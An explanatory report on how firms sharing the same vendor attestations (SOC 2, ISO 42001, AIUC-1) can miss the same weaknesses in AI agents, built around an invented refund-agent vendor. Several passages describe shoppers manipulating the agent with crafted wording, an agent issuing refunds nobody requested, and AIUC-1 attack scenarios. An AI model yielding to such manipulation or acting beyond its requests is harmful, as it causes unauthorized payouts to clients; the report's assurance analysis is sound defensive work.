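# Correlated blind spots when many firms rely on the same AI vendor attestations

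## What vendor attestations are and why many firms share them

A vendor attestation is a statement that outsiders rely on to judge a vendor's controls. Controls are the rules, checks and technical safeguards that protect a company's systems and its customers' data, such as limits on who can log in, rules about who must approve software changes, and procedures for responding to a break-in. Most attestations are reports or certificates that an outside assessor issues after examining the vendor. A relying firm is a customer that accepts such a document instead of examining the vendor itself.

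The practice grew up around cloud providers, payroll processors and other companies that hold their customers' data. It now extends to companies that sell AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as to produce text. Large buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 reports to judge a vendor's security, according to *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026). Auditors issued 23% more of these reports in 2023 than in 2022, according to a KPMG finding cited in *SOC 2 Reports* (Mannepalli, 2025). Relying on the same few documents saves firms a great deal of work, but anything those documents omit is missing from every firm's view of the vendor.

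### From one audit to hundreds of customers

Vendors often seek a SOC 2 report because a contract with a business partner requires one, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The vendor's managers write a description of the system that the audit will cover. They also sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls in it are suitable. In the longer kind of audit, they assert that the controls worked over a stated period as well. The vendor then hires an auditor, which must be a firm of US-licensed certified public accountants (CPAs). The auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion on the same points.

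A standard-setter writes the criteria used in an attestation. For SOC 2, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, writes both the rules for conducting the examination and the Trust Services Criteria, which the auditor uses to evaluate the vendor's controls.

Many vendors also use a compliance platform, which is software that collects audit evidence and often introduces the vendor to an auditor. The platform can connect to the vendor's systems and automatically pull records that staff used to send in as dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. According to the Journal of Accountancy, dozens of companies now sell these tools. Most are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign the audit opinion, but some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, that can.

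According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the finished report is meant only for the vendor, its present and prospective customers, business partners and regulators, provided that they know enough about the system to understand it. The vendor sends a copy to each customer that asks. The auditor does not repeat any tests for additional copies, and the vendor pays nothing extra for them. Someone in the customer's security or purchasing department reads or at least files the report, and the purchase goes ahead.

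Because the vendor writes the description, it also proposes the audit boundary, which is the set of systems, products and suppliers that the assessment covers. A customer may use a product outside that boundary and still receive the same report as everyone else. Mannepalli once wrongly assumed that a cloud backup vendor's SOC 2 report covered mobile access.

### The documents a buyer is likely to receive

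SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations dating from 2011. A SOC 2 report can address five areas: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Security is the baseline, and Mannepalli notes that vendors often leave privacy out unless a regulation requires it. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a Type II report covers how they operated over a period and includes the auditor's tests and results, which a careful reader can assess. Platforms advertise SOC 2 "compliance", but accountants do not use that word in these examinations because the auditor issues an opinion.

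An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish the standard, whose 2022 revision has 93 controls in four groups: organizational, people, physical and technological. ISO puts the number of certified organizations in the tens of thousands and describes certification as voluntary, though companies often seek it to reassure customers. NSF, one of the bodies that issue certificates, says in *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System* that a certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year.

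ISO 42001 applies the same approach to artificial intelligence. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and monitoring with which an organization governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. Outside certification bodies also do the auditing here, and ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets out what those bodies must do to show that they are competent and consistent. The certificate covers the organization, which can govern its AI work in an orderly way and still sell an agent that behaves badly.

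AIUC-1 is the newest of the group and the only one written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in July 2025, and AIUC's chief executive likened it to SOC 2 (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). It assesses a particular deployment of an agent under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society (Sigman, 2026, *What is AIUC-1?*). Certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, with further tests each quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the accounting firm that became the first authorized auditor. Schellman gathers the evidence, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. In October 2026, Bramwell reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA had teamed up with AIUC on an assurance certification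 for AI systems and agents. That certification is in a pilot phase, and its full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

A security questionnaire is a list of questions about a vendor's controls, often copied from an industry template. A customer sends it to the vendor, whose own staff fill it in. The answers are attestations in the broad sense, because customers rely on them, but no one outside the vendor has to check them.

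### An invented example: the refund-agent vendor

Suppose a vendor's AI agent issues refunds for 100 client firms. When a shopper writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order and either returns the money or declines. The vendor holds a SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate. Its agent runs on one model provider, which supplies the underlying AI model, and one cloud provider, whose computers the vendor rents.

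This vendor and all the figures about it are invented, but its collection of documents is plausible. Fieldguide (2026), which sells an AI platform to auditors, announced an AIUC-1 certification that it holds alongside an ISO 42001 certification and a SOC 2 Type II report.

### The case for sharing

If none of these documents existed and each of the 100 clients could spare one day of a security specialist's time, together they would spend 100 days on the vendor. Nearly all of them would spend the day on the same first steps, asking for the written policies and looking at how staff log in, and nobody would reach the problems that take a week to find. One competent auditor with twenty days would get much further with a fifth of the effort. The auditor would probably also see more. A vendor can open its internal records to one professional firm under contract, but it would have good reason to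 refuse 100 clients, since each outsider with access is a security risk.

Small customers gain the most, because a shop with five employees has no security specialist to send to the vendor but receives the same report as the vendor's largest client. There is some evidence that large clients' demands carry over to everyone else. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of Danish software suppliers, quotes one supplier as saying of its clients that "they all ask for the same." The supplier described investing early in being able to demonstrate security, and said that once it could meet the strictest client's requirements, "everybody else is just happy that you do." This is one supplier's account of what satisfies clients, and they could be just as satisfied if the strictest client had asked for the wrong things.

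Sharing an attestation spares vendors repeated examination. Schellman says that "bespoke risk assessments" for each customer slow down purchasing, and it proposes a common standard instead. Schellman sells audits and so has an interest in the argument, but the complaint is plausible, because 100 clients with 100 lists of questions would tie up the same few engineers who would otherwise be fixing things. An audit can also help the vendor directly. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security treat an auditor's findings as a chance to improve their controls.

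All of this assumes a competent audit that covers what the clients need to know. Even then, a vendor with a good report can still have an incident. Mannepalli gives the example of Twilio, a communications company that had SOC 2 Type II status in 2022 when attackers used text messages to trick employees into giving up their credentials, and so reached customer data. The breach shows how little a relying firm can infer from the existence of a report alone, though it does not show that the audit was poor or that 100 separate reviews would have done better.

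### Correlated blind spots and where they come from

A correlated blind spot is a weakness that many firms relying on vendor attestations miss together because they depend on the same criteria, auditor, supplier or example.

Suppose the refund agent has a flaw that lets a shopper get a refund for an order that never existed by wording a complaint in a certain way. Each of 100 clients, reviewing the agent independently, has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while a single shared audit has a 90% chance. With separate reviews, an average of 90 clients miss it. With the shared audit, the average falls to 10, because either all the clients learn of the flaw or none do. The shared audit is far better for the typical client, but it raises the chance that all 100 miss the flaw from about 0.003% (0.9 raised to the power of 100) to 10%.

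The real gap is smaller, because the calculation assumes the 100 reviews are independent. If every client uses the same questionnaire template, a question missing from the template is missing from all 100 reviews. One client's discovery also helps the other 99 only if that client tells them or the vendor. The gap still favors separate reviews, and it matters most when harm can hit all the clients at once. A vendor or its insurer can cover one client's loss from false refunds, but if a fraudster uses the same wording at 100 clients in one week, the total may exceed what either can pay.

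This is why a few independent checks can be worth having even when a shared audit is good. An independent check is an examination whose scope, evidence and examiner do not come from the attestation it tests. For example, a client makes an independent check when it sends the refund agent fifty false claims it wrote itself, but not when it asks the vendor for a second copy of the auditor's findings.

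Firms can end up with the same blind spot in four ways, and each one affects a different group of firms.

An auditor tests a vendor against a set of criteria, so a risk the criteria omit can go untested at every vendor they cover, however careful the auditor. The SOC 2 criteria predate AI agents. A draft revision would add points on model monitoring and prompt manipulation (wording that steers an AI model away from its instructions), but it would apply only to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. An auditor could find the refund vendor's logins and backups in order without ever testing whether someone could persuade the agent to pay out money it shouldn't.

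Poor work by one auditor or platform affects the customers of every vendor that used it, so a firm that spreads its purchases over several vendors may gain no protection. Auditors who spoke to the Journal of Accountancy worry about small accounting firms that sign very large numbers of SOC 2 reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from such a source are identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with the cheap providers, which is a reason for some caution, but the AICPA is taking the general problem seriously. It has announced on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations against one compliance vendor.

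Vendors may also share a supplier that falls outside all of their audits. Under SOC 2, a vendor that depends on another company can either include that company's services in its report (the inclusive method) or leave them out (the carve-out method). Mannepalli has seen carve-outs where the excluded company ran critical infrastructure. If the refund vendor carves out its model provider and its cloud provider, its 100 clients learn nothing about either from the report, and the same is true for clients of any other vendor that carves out those two suppliers. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (2026) introduces the term "transitive trust" for this kind of dependence, in which customers trust the service they can see while its security depends partly on companies they rarely see, select or evaluate.

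When the model provider is one of the largest AI developers, a relying firm can only partly count on someone else having examined it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessments of these developers' systems vary substantially in scope, access and rigor, and that the developers frequently update the systems without letting assessors re-examine them.

Finally, firms accept a document because other firms did. Participants in the Danish interviews used "social proof", meaning what others use and approve, to judge outside software, although some warned against relying on it alone. Relying on other firms' approval is sensible when those firms have looked carefully, but more firms accept a document than read it. The refund vendor's fortieth client sees 39 company names on the vendor's website and is reassured. If only one of those companies read the SOC 2 report closely, the 39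 names provide no more assurance than that one reading, and the client cannot tell this from the list.

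## Reading a SOC 2 report on an AI agent vendor

A SOC 2 report usually has four parts: the auditor's opinion, a signed assertion by the vendor's management, management's description of the system, and a table of controls with the auditor's tests and results. Some vendors add a fifth part with their replies to the auditor's findings, which the auditor does not vouch for. A reviewer should first check that the report is Type II, since a Type I report has no tests. A SOC 3 report, a shorter version that vendors can post on their websites, also omits the tests, according to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020).

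### The opinion and the dates

The auditor's opinion comes in four forms. An unqualified opinion, often called a clean opinion, means the auditor found that, in all material respects, the description was accurate, the controls were suitably designed and, in a Type II report, the controls worked. In a qualified opinion, the auditor agrees except on stated points. An adverse opinion means the problems are too widespread for a qualified opinion, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide.

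One warning sign is a qualified opinion that the vendor's sales staff describe as a pass. How much the qualification matters depends on the product. For the refund agent's 100 clients, a qualification about visitor badges at the vendor's office would matter little, but one about how engineers approve software changes would matter a lot. An engineer who can change the agent's instructions without review can change who gets paid.

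The two dates that matter in a Type II report are the end of the period the auditor tested and the day the auditor signed. Suppose the refund vendor's report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and the auditor signed it in August. A client reading it in December 2026 is relying on evidence between five and seventeen months old, which is normal. A three-month period is weaker evidence if the product has been on sale for years. A gap between one report's period and the next is also a weakness, because no auditor tested anything during the gap.

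Vendors cover the months since the audit period ended with a bridge letter, which states that nothing material has changed. The online guide *SOC 2* (2026) notes that the vendor's management writes this letter without the auditor's involvement. With AI agents, the letter can leave out a change of model. If the refund vendor moved its agent to a newer model in September, its managers could honestly call that a routine upgrade and report no material change, since the procedure for approving upgrades stayed the same. A client should ask directly whether the model has changed since the audit period ended.

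### The audit boundary and the chosen criteria

The auditor's opinion covers the system as the vendor described it, so an inaccurate description makes the opinion misleading even when every control passes. A vendor can commission a report on the whole company, one division or a single function. A company that started with a chatbot and later added a refund agent may have a valid report that covers only the chatbot.

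The reviewer should look in the description for the product's name, the AI model it runs on and the systems it can reach, which for the refund agent are the order database and the payment system. A description is weak if it covers "the platform" without mentioning an agent, or if it refers the reader to a web page for the details. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) reports that, under the AICPA's revised guidance, vendors should describe their main commitments in enough detail, and that references to descriptions published elsewhere are often insufficient.

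Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists 61 criteria. Only the security category is mandatory, and it uses 33 of them, known as the common criteria. The vendor can add availability (3 more), confidentiality (2), processing integrity (5) and privacy (18). A security-only report on the refund agent omits processing integrity, the category closest to what clients care about. It also omits privacy, although shoppers' complaints include their names, addresses and sometimes their medical reasons for returning something.

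The category names can also mislead. The AICPA notes that the availability category sets no minimum level of performance and does not cover what the system's functions do. A vendor could earn a clean opinion on availability even if its agent's output is nearly always wrong.

Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives come from the vendor's commitments to its customers, in contracts, service agreements and public statements, and from the system requirements that follow from them. The auditor therefore measures the vendor largely against its own promises. If the refund vendor's standard contract promises that a person will approve every refund above $200, an auditor examining processing integrity can test that promise. If the contract promises "industry-standard security" and nothing about what the agent may do, the auditor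 has much less to test, and the vendor has an easier examination. The description's list of commitments is short and worth reading closely.

### Suppliers left out and controls left to the client

A vendor that carves out a supplier should name it, or at least describe what it does, and list the controls that the vendor expects the supplier to run. The refund vendor's list should include both its cloud provider and its model provider. A list with the cloud provider alone is a weak answer, because the agent cannot work without a model and the reader cannot tell who supplies it. (Many vendors carve out the same few model providers, a problem that no single report can reveal.)

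A vendor that carves out a supplier must still supervise it. One of the common criteria requires the vendor to assess and manage risks from its suppliers and business partners, and the accompanying guidance extends this to the suppliers' own suppliers. Auditors test this requirement in very different ways. Giordano (2026), whose consultancy helps clients through these audits, reports that until 2024 most clients answered with a list of suppliers and a screenshot of an annual review meeting. Three of the five auditors the consultancy works with now pick three to five suppliers at random. For each, they ask for a dated risk assessment, the security commitment in the contract, and proof that someone monitored the supplier.

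This is one consultancy's experience, but it gives a reviewer something to look for in the test table. Even the stricter method can miss the model provider, the supplier that matters most. If the refund vendor has 40 suppliers and its auditor picks four at random, the model provider has only a 10% chance of being picked.

The report also lists controls that the client must run itself, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. The vendor designed its system on the assumption that clients run these controls, and the auditor's opinion depends on the same assumption. Typical examples are removing former employees' logins and choosing who may change settings. For an AI agent that issues refunds, the list should also cover the maximum refund and who reviews the payment log.

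Weak lists either contain only generic items about passwords and nothing about the agent, or assign the client the hardest job in a single line, such as "customers are responsible for reviewing the agent's outputs." All 100 clients receive that line, and a client that skips the list will probably assume that the vendor does the reviewing. If most of them skip it, almost nobody is checking the refunds, even though the auditor has done nothing wrong.

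### Tests, results and exceptions

The table of tests is the longest and most useful part of a Type II report. Each row lists a control, how the auditor tested it, and the result. Auditors have four basic methods: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records, and repeating the control themselves. Asking is the weakest, and the profession's guidance does not accept it alone as sufficient evidence that a control worked. A row that reads "inquired of the engineering manager, who stated that all changes are reviewed" is therefore weak evidence. A good row would show that the auditor took 25 software changes from the period and inspected the approval for each.

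An auditor's sample can miss failures. Suppose the refund vendor made 300 changes in the year and 15 of them skipped review. An auditor who picks 25 at random has about one chance in four of seeing none of the 15. "No exceptions noted" is therefore good evidence that a control was not failing most of the time, and weaker evidence that it never failed. Some controls also go unused during the audit period. If the vendor recorded no security incidents, the auditor had no real response to examine and should state this in the result. That row does not show that the control works in practice.

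An exception is a case where the auditor found that a control did not work as described. A clean opinion can come with several exceptions, because the auditor may judge that the vendor met the criteria anyway. The reviewer should read every exception, along with the number of failures, the sample size and the vendor's reply. Suppose that 2 of the refund vendor's 25 sampled changes went live without a second engineer's approval, and the vendor replies that both were emergency fixes. That may be fine, but the client should ask whether either fix altered the instructions that the agent gives its model.

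A report with no exceptions may come from a careful vendor or from an auditor who did little, so it is not necessarily better than a report with three. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board, which oversees accountants' reviews of other accounting firms' work, is watching for SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, sample sizes and testing procedures.

### Why a clean report can leave the agent out

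A report can do well at all of these steps and still contain no test of how the agent behaves. The Trust Services Criteria date from 2017, and EY notes that the AICPA's 2022 revision changed only the points of focus, which are short guidance notes under each criterion. None of the 61 criterion titles listed by Open Security Architecture mentions AI or model behavior. Several criteria come close to covering agent behavior, but none covers it fully.

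The change management criterion covers whether the vendor tests and approves changes before they go live. An auditor can conclude that the vendor meets it by finding a record of a test and an approval for each sampled change. The auditor doesn't have to check whether those tests included a shopper who lies to the agent.

Another criterion requires the vendor to monitor its systems for anomalies that indicate malicious acts, natural disasters or errors. The vendor could meet it by watching for strange logins and overloaded servers without tracking what share of claims the agent approves. That share could rise from 60% to 80% over six months without triggering an alert if the model's behavior drifted, perhaps because the provider had updated it or shoppers had started writing differently.

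An agent may also take actions that no human asked for. The guidance on monitoring lists threats such as outsiders getting in, stolen credentials, and staff misusing valid access. The refund agent fits none of these. It works through an account that has permission to issue refunds, so a wrong refund looks the same as a right one in the log. The same is true if the agent reads a courier's notice about a lost van and refunds forty shoppers who never complained. The 2022 guidance helps a little by including software accounts in access reviews. A vendor that follows it may limit the agent to the payment system and a maximum refund amount, but the criteria do not require anyone to test how the agent behaves within those limits.

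One reasonable defense of the criteria is that they are deliberately general, so that one set can serve both a payroll processor and an AI company. The AICPA tells managers and auditors to use judgment, and managers may adapt the points of focus or consider other characteristics instead. An auditor who understands AI can cover a good deal under the existing criteria. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, suggests procedures for corrupted data and model drift that may include logging and monitoring the model's behavior and keeping a version record of every change to it. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* covers a wider range of issues, including model reliability, bias, and whether the audit team has the necessary skills.

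These are each firm's own additions, so one agent vendor's auditor may have examined the monitoring of the model for a whole year while another's never raised it, and both vendors will hold a clean report under the same criteria. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a vendor's controls need not address every point of focus, and the vendor and auditor together should determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. Open Security Architecture used AI models as raters to match the criteria to controls in a US government catalogue, and included only 135 of the 385 matches in the AICPA's own mapping. Some of that difference comes from method, since the AICPA's mapping includes every related control, but it still shows how loosely a criterion determines which controls belong under it.

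Under the profession's rules, suitable criteria must not omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of people who rely on the result. For a client buying a refund agent, whether a shopper can talk the agent into paying is surely one of those factors. However, the AICPA's standards treat criteria as suitable by definition if they are issued by a body its council has designated, and the committee behind the Trust Services Criteria is one. An individual auditor therefore has little reason to ask whether the criteria are complete for an AI agent.

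A reviewer can quickly check whether the audit covered the AI agent by searching the test table for "model", "prompt" and "agent". If none of these terms appear, the auditor probably did not run tests specific to AI agents. If any do, their significance depends on what the auditor tested. For example, an inspection of the logging settings shows that the vendor logs the model's output, but not that anyone reads the logs.

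### The AICPA's proposed changes

In late October 2026, the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria meant to close part of this gap. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027. According to Umesh, the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove unneeded ones and add requirements in areas that need more attention. New points of focus would cover model monitoring, prompt manipulation, AI governance, data poisoning (planting bad data where a model will learn from it), training data, disclosure of AI-generated output and the risks of automated decisions. KPMG expects the new criteria to be designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3 examinations. The current set is also used to examine manufacturers' supply chains and company-wide cybersecurity.

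It matters to clients that the AI material takes the form of points of focus, because under the current rules an auditor need not assess each one. If that rule stays, the refund vendor could still get a clean report even if nobody had tested the agent by trying to manipulate it, although its auditor would find the omission harder to justify than today. A criterion would be a stronger requirement, because an auditor normally has to reach a conclusion on every criterion in the chosen categories.

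A criterion on AI could work even though some vendors use none, because the existing rules let auditors set aside a criterion that has no bearing on the service. They do this with the criterion on collecting personal information when a vendor does not collect any directly. A relying firm that wants auditors to test agents could make this argument to the working group before the comment period closes.

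The revision's timing also limits its usefulness to current buyers. It would apply only from the end of December 2027, so a twelve-month examination under the new criteria might not produce a report until early 2029. The draft allows early adoption, and clients can ask for it when they renew a contract.

*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AICPA also asked for comments on the criteria vendors follow when they describe their systems, which date from 2018. Changing these criteria could help readers of agent reports as much as new tests would. If vendors had to state which model an agent uses, which systems it can act on and what it may do without approval, a client could compare that description with the test table and see when no tested control covers the agent. This would take vendors little effort,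 since they already have the information.

Neither proposal is final as of early December 2026. Buyers who want the agent itself tested may have to ask for a second document, such as the certificate for AI agents that the AICPA is piloting with AIUC. Bramwell reports that the two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI agents.

### How many customers read these reports

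There is little evidence on how many customers obtain a vendor's SOC 2 report, read past the opinion, or notice which suppliers the vendor carved out. Most of the available evidence concerns something else. KPMG found that the number of reports auditors issued rose 23% in 2023, and Underhill describes how buyers use SOC 2 in purchasing, which is evidence of demand.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal, such as Mannepalli's mistake about the backup vendor and the Danish supplier's remark about easily satisfied clients. We can't estimate from either what share of customers read the reports carefully. A firm deciding how far to trust other customers' diligence should treat the number of careful readers as unknown, and possibly very small.

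Vendors could supply better data than a survey. The refund vendor knows how many of its 100 clients requested the report, and how many then asked a question that only someone who had read the test table would think of. A prospective client can ask how many existing clients raised the two unapproved software changes. If the answer is none, the 39 company names on the website are even weaker evidence than they seemed.

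### What the refund vendor's clean report establishes

Put together, the invented report is a Type II report with a clean opinion on security alone, covering the year to 30 June 2026. The cloud and model providers are carved out. Assuming that the auditor was competent, a client can reasonably conclude that during that year:

- the vendor gave employees access according to their jobs and removed it when they left;
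- engineers usually had a colleague approve software changes, with 2 exceptions in a sample of 25;
- the vendor watched its systems for break-ins and had a procedure for responding to them;
- it had some process for reviewing its suppliers.

This is useful because it makes a former employee less likely to steal the shoppers' data, and few of the 100 clients could have verified it themselves.

Nobody checked whether the agent pays the right people, because the vendor did not include processing integrity in the audit and no row in the test table concerns the agent's decisions. All 100 clients would probably also assume that somebody had checked. The flaw that lets a shopper collect a refund for an order that never existed could have been there all year without affecting any test result. Adding processing integrity would have helped only if the vendor's specifications stated which claims the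 agent must refuse.

The vendor replaced the model in September, after the audit period ended. The report therefore doesn't cover the agent clients are using now, though clients would also assume that it does. The vendor followed its change procedure correctly and truthfully reported no material change to the controls in its bridge letter. But the auditor never saw the new model, which may be better or worse at spotting false claims.

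The third mistake is to think that the opinion covers everyone who handles the shoppers' messages. The vendor carved the model provider out of the report, although that company receives the text of each complaint, including any personal details. The opinion's only link to the model provider is the auditor's test of how the refund vendor reviews its suppliers, and the sample for that test may not have included it. A client can check this by asking the vendor for its latest risk assessment of the model provider and looking at its date.

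## Judging certificates made for AI agents

The refund vendor's SOC 2 report contains no test of its agent, so a client would naturally turn to the vendor's other two documents, its ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates. The client may also find the vendor in the STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) Registry, a public list of cloud and AI companies and their controls run by the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance. The two certificates and the registry listing can appear as similar badges on a vendor's website, but they cover very different things.

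### What each one examines

An ISO 42001 audit covers how a company manages its AI work. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes two stages. The auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks how it works in practice. At the refund vendor, the auditor would look for a risk assessment of the agent and signs that somebody acted on it, but would not test the agent by sending it a false claim.

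ISO 42001's main strength is that outsiders supervise the auditors. National accreditation bodies decide who may issue accredited certificates. The rules for certification bodies cover impartiality, conflicts of interest and financing, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). BSI, a British certification company, holds accreditation for ISO 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies.

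STAR for AI, the registry's program for AI services, is based on the AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance's own catalog of controls. In the simplest kind of listing, a vendor states how it meets those controls. A listing can also show certificates the vendor earned elsewhere. The registry already accepted ISO 42001 certificates, and in June the Alliance announced that listed companies could add an AIUC-1 mark (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). A client that sees STAR, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 badges on the refund vendor's website may therefore be seeing the results of only two assessments.

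AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that involves attacking the agent. The text of the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* shows that AIUC-1 applies to one system, although the listing carries the company's name.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO 42001 | STAR for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | One agent's behavior and the controls around it | The company's system for managing AI | The vendor's stated controls, plus any certificates it adds |
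| Who writes the criteria | AIUC, with a consortium of contributors | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Who runs the tests | AIUC attacks the agent; an audit firm reviews controls | A certification body audits the company; the audit includes no attacks on the agent | Nobody, for a vendor's own statement |
| Who accredits the auditors | AIUC | National accreditation bodies | Depends on the added certificate |
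| Who pays | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| How often assessors return | Every quarter for the agent, every year for controls | Every year, with a new certificate every three years | Depends on the added certificate |
| What a customer sees | The certificate and, if the vendor shares it, the audit report | The certificate; the audit report normally stays with the vendor | A public web page |

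AIUC-1 differs from the other schemes compared here in that AIUC accredits its own auditors; vendors pay under all of them. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, concludes that calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority. This is common in a young market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in the UK alone, few if any of which hold certification from the national accreditation body.

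AIUC does better on openness. Anyone can read the AIUC-1 requirements on AIUC's website, whereas the details of ISO 42001 are behind a paywall, according to arc42's *AIUC-1*.

A client should also check who did the work behind each badge. The audit firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, accreditation for ISO 42001, and a SOC 2 practice. If one such firm produced all three of the refund vendor's documents, a careless reviewer there could weaken all three.

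### Certifying the refund agent under AIUC-1

AIUC revises its standard on the first of January, April, July and October, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers. On that schedule, the edition in force in early December 2026 dates from 1 October. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large block of controls for voice agents. A client should ask which edition the vendor's certificate refers to.

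AIUC and the vendor first set the scope by listing what the agent can do, which data it can read and when it must hand over to a person. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so, as Zeltser points out, the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. Sigman writes that companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest. A vendor that only wanted the badge could instead certify, say, an agent that looks up orders and leave out the one that pays refunds. Zeltser advises clients to check that the scope names the particular agent, tools, model versions and data flows, because a vague entry such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the client uses.

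AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and helps the vendor close them. The whole process takes most companies four to eight weeks, according to Sigman. The help probably makes agents safer, but it also means AIUC tests safeguards it has advised on. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because people are bad at spotting faults in their own advice.

The attacks come next. Why You Should Join describes a hypothetical support chatbot much like the refund agent. An early attack gets it to pay a full refund against the vendor's policy. The vendor adds a policy check and human approval for large amounts, and AIUC repeats the failed cases until the agent passes. Human testers also try attacks that unfold over several steps, which a prepared script would miss.

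The number of tests is less informative than it seems. Mindgard explains that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many versions of the same attack, such as one hidden instruction written in several languages. KPMG (2026) reports that one of its agents, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 tests before certification. A client of the refund vendor should ask how many tests involved an attempt to get money, since a test for offensive language has little to do with refunds.

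An audit firm reviews the controls around the agent. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers only this part of the work, as Schellman does. At the refund vendor, the auditor would want to know who approves a change of model, whether the logs record every refund, and who must act if the agent starts paying the wrong people. Sources differ on how far documents can replace tests. Zeltser writes that documentation alone can satisfy some judgment-based controls in the safety and society categories, while Mindgard describes live attacks as a condition for passing the safety category. Asking the vendor for its safety test results would settle this question for that vendor.

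A certificate lasts twelve months, but the quarterly retests are an advantage over the SOC 2 report. A retest by the end of December should cover the model that the refund vendor adopted in September. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, though, and Zeltser advises asking for evidence from the latest retest. Mindgard found no published rule on what happens after a failed retest, so a client should ask whether AIUC would suspend the certificate and whether anyone would tell the vendor's customers.

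A certified vendor can buy liability insurance for the agent's mistakes, with limits of up to $50 million. According to AIUC's launch statement, reported by Reinsurance News, the cost and availability of cover depend directly on audit results. In the newsletter's example, a change to the chatbot's refund tool causes several thousand dollars of unauthorized refunds, and the insurer pays the loss above the amount the vendor agreed to bear. The insurance is optional, so a client can't assume a certified vendor has it.

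If the scope is right, the AIUC-1 certificate gives the refund vendor's clients evidence that an outside tester tried to trick the agent into paying and that the vendor fixed the problems the tester found.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a new certification. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. For the refund vendor, it would cover both the company's general controls and the agent's behavior.

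While the scheme is in its pilot phase, it is most useful for a buyer to find out how much the accounting firm vouches for. The firm might give an opinion only on the vendor's controls and attach AIUC's test results. AIUC's testing would then get no more outside scrutiny than it does now. The firm might instead examine how AIUC chose and ran the tests, which would add an examiner that could lose its license and whose work is subject to review by other accountants.

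Many more firms will probably accept AIUC-1 because of the AICPA's name. If so, any weakness in AIUC's tests will affect more buyers, many of whom will assume that the accountants checked the tests.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the most consequential issue with AIUC-1. He cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more when more vendors certify, so it has a reason to write requirements that vendors can meet, pass agents that nearly meet them, and approve auditors whom vendors find easy to work with. These incentives don't show that AIUC has done any of this.

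Many of the organizations that vouch for AIUC-1 have ties to it. KPMG announced in one statement that it had been certified and would join the consortium that shapes the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, which now displays the mark in its registry, is a technical contributor. The voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to earn the certificate, bought the first insurance policy linked to it, and contributed technical advice to the standard, according to Mindgard. These organizations may well have joined because they think the standard is good, but a client should not count their support as separate outside opinions.

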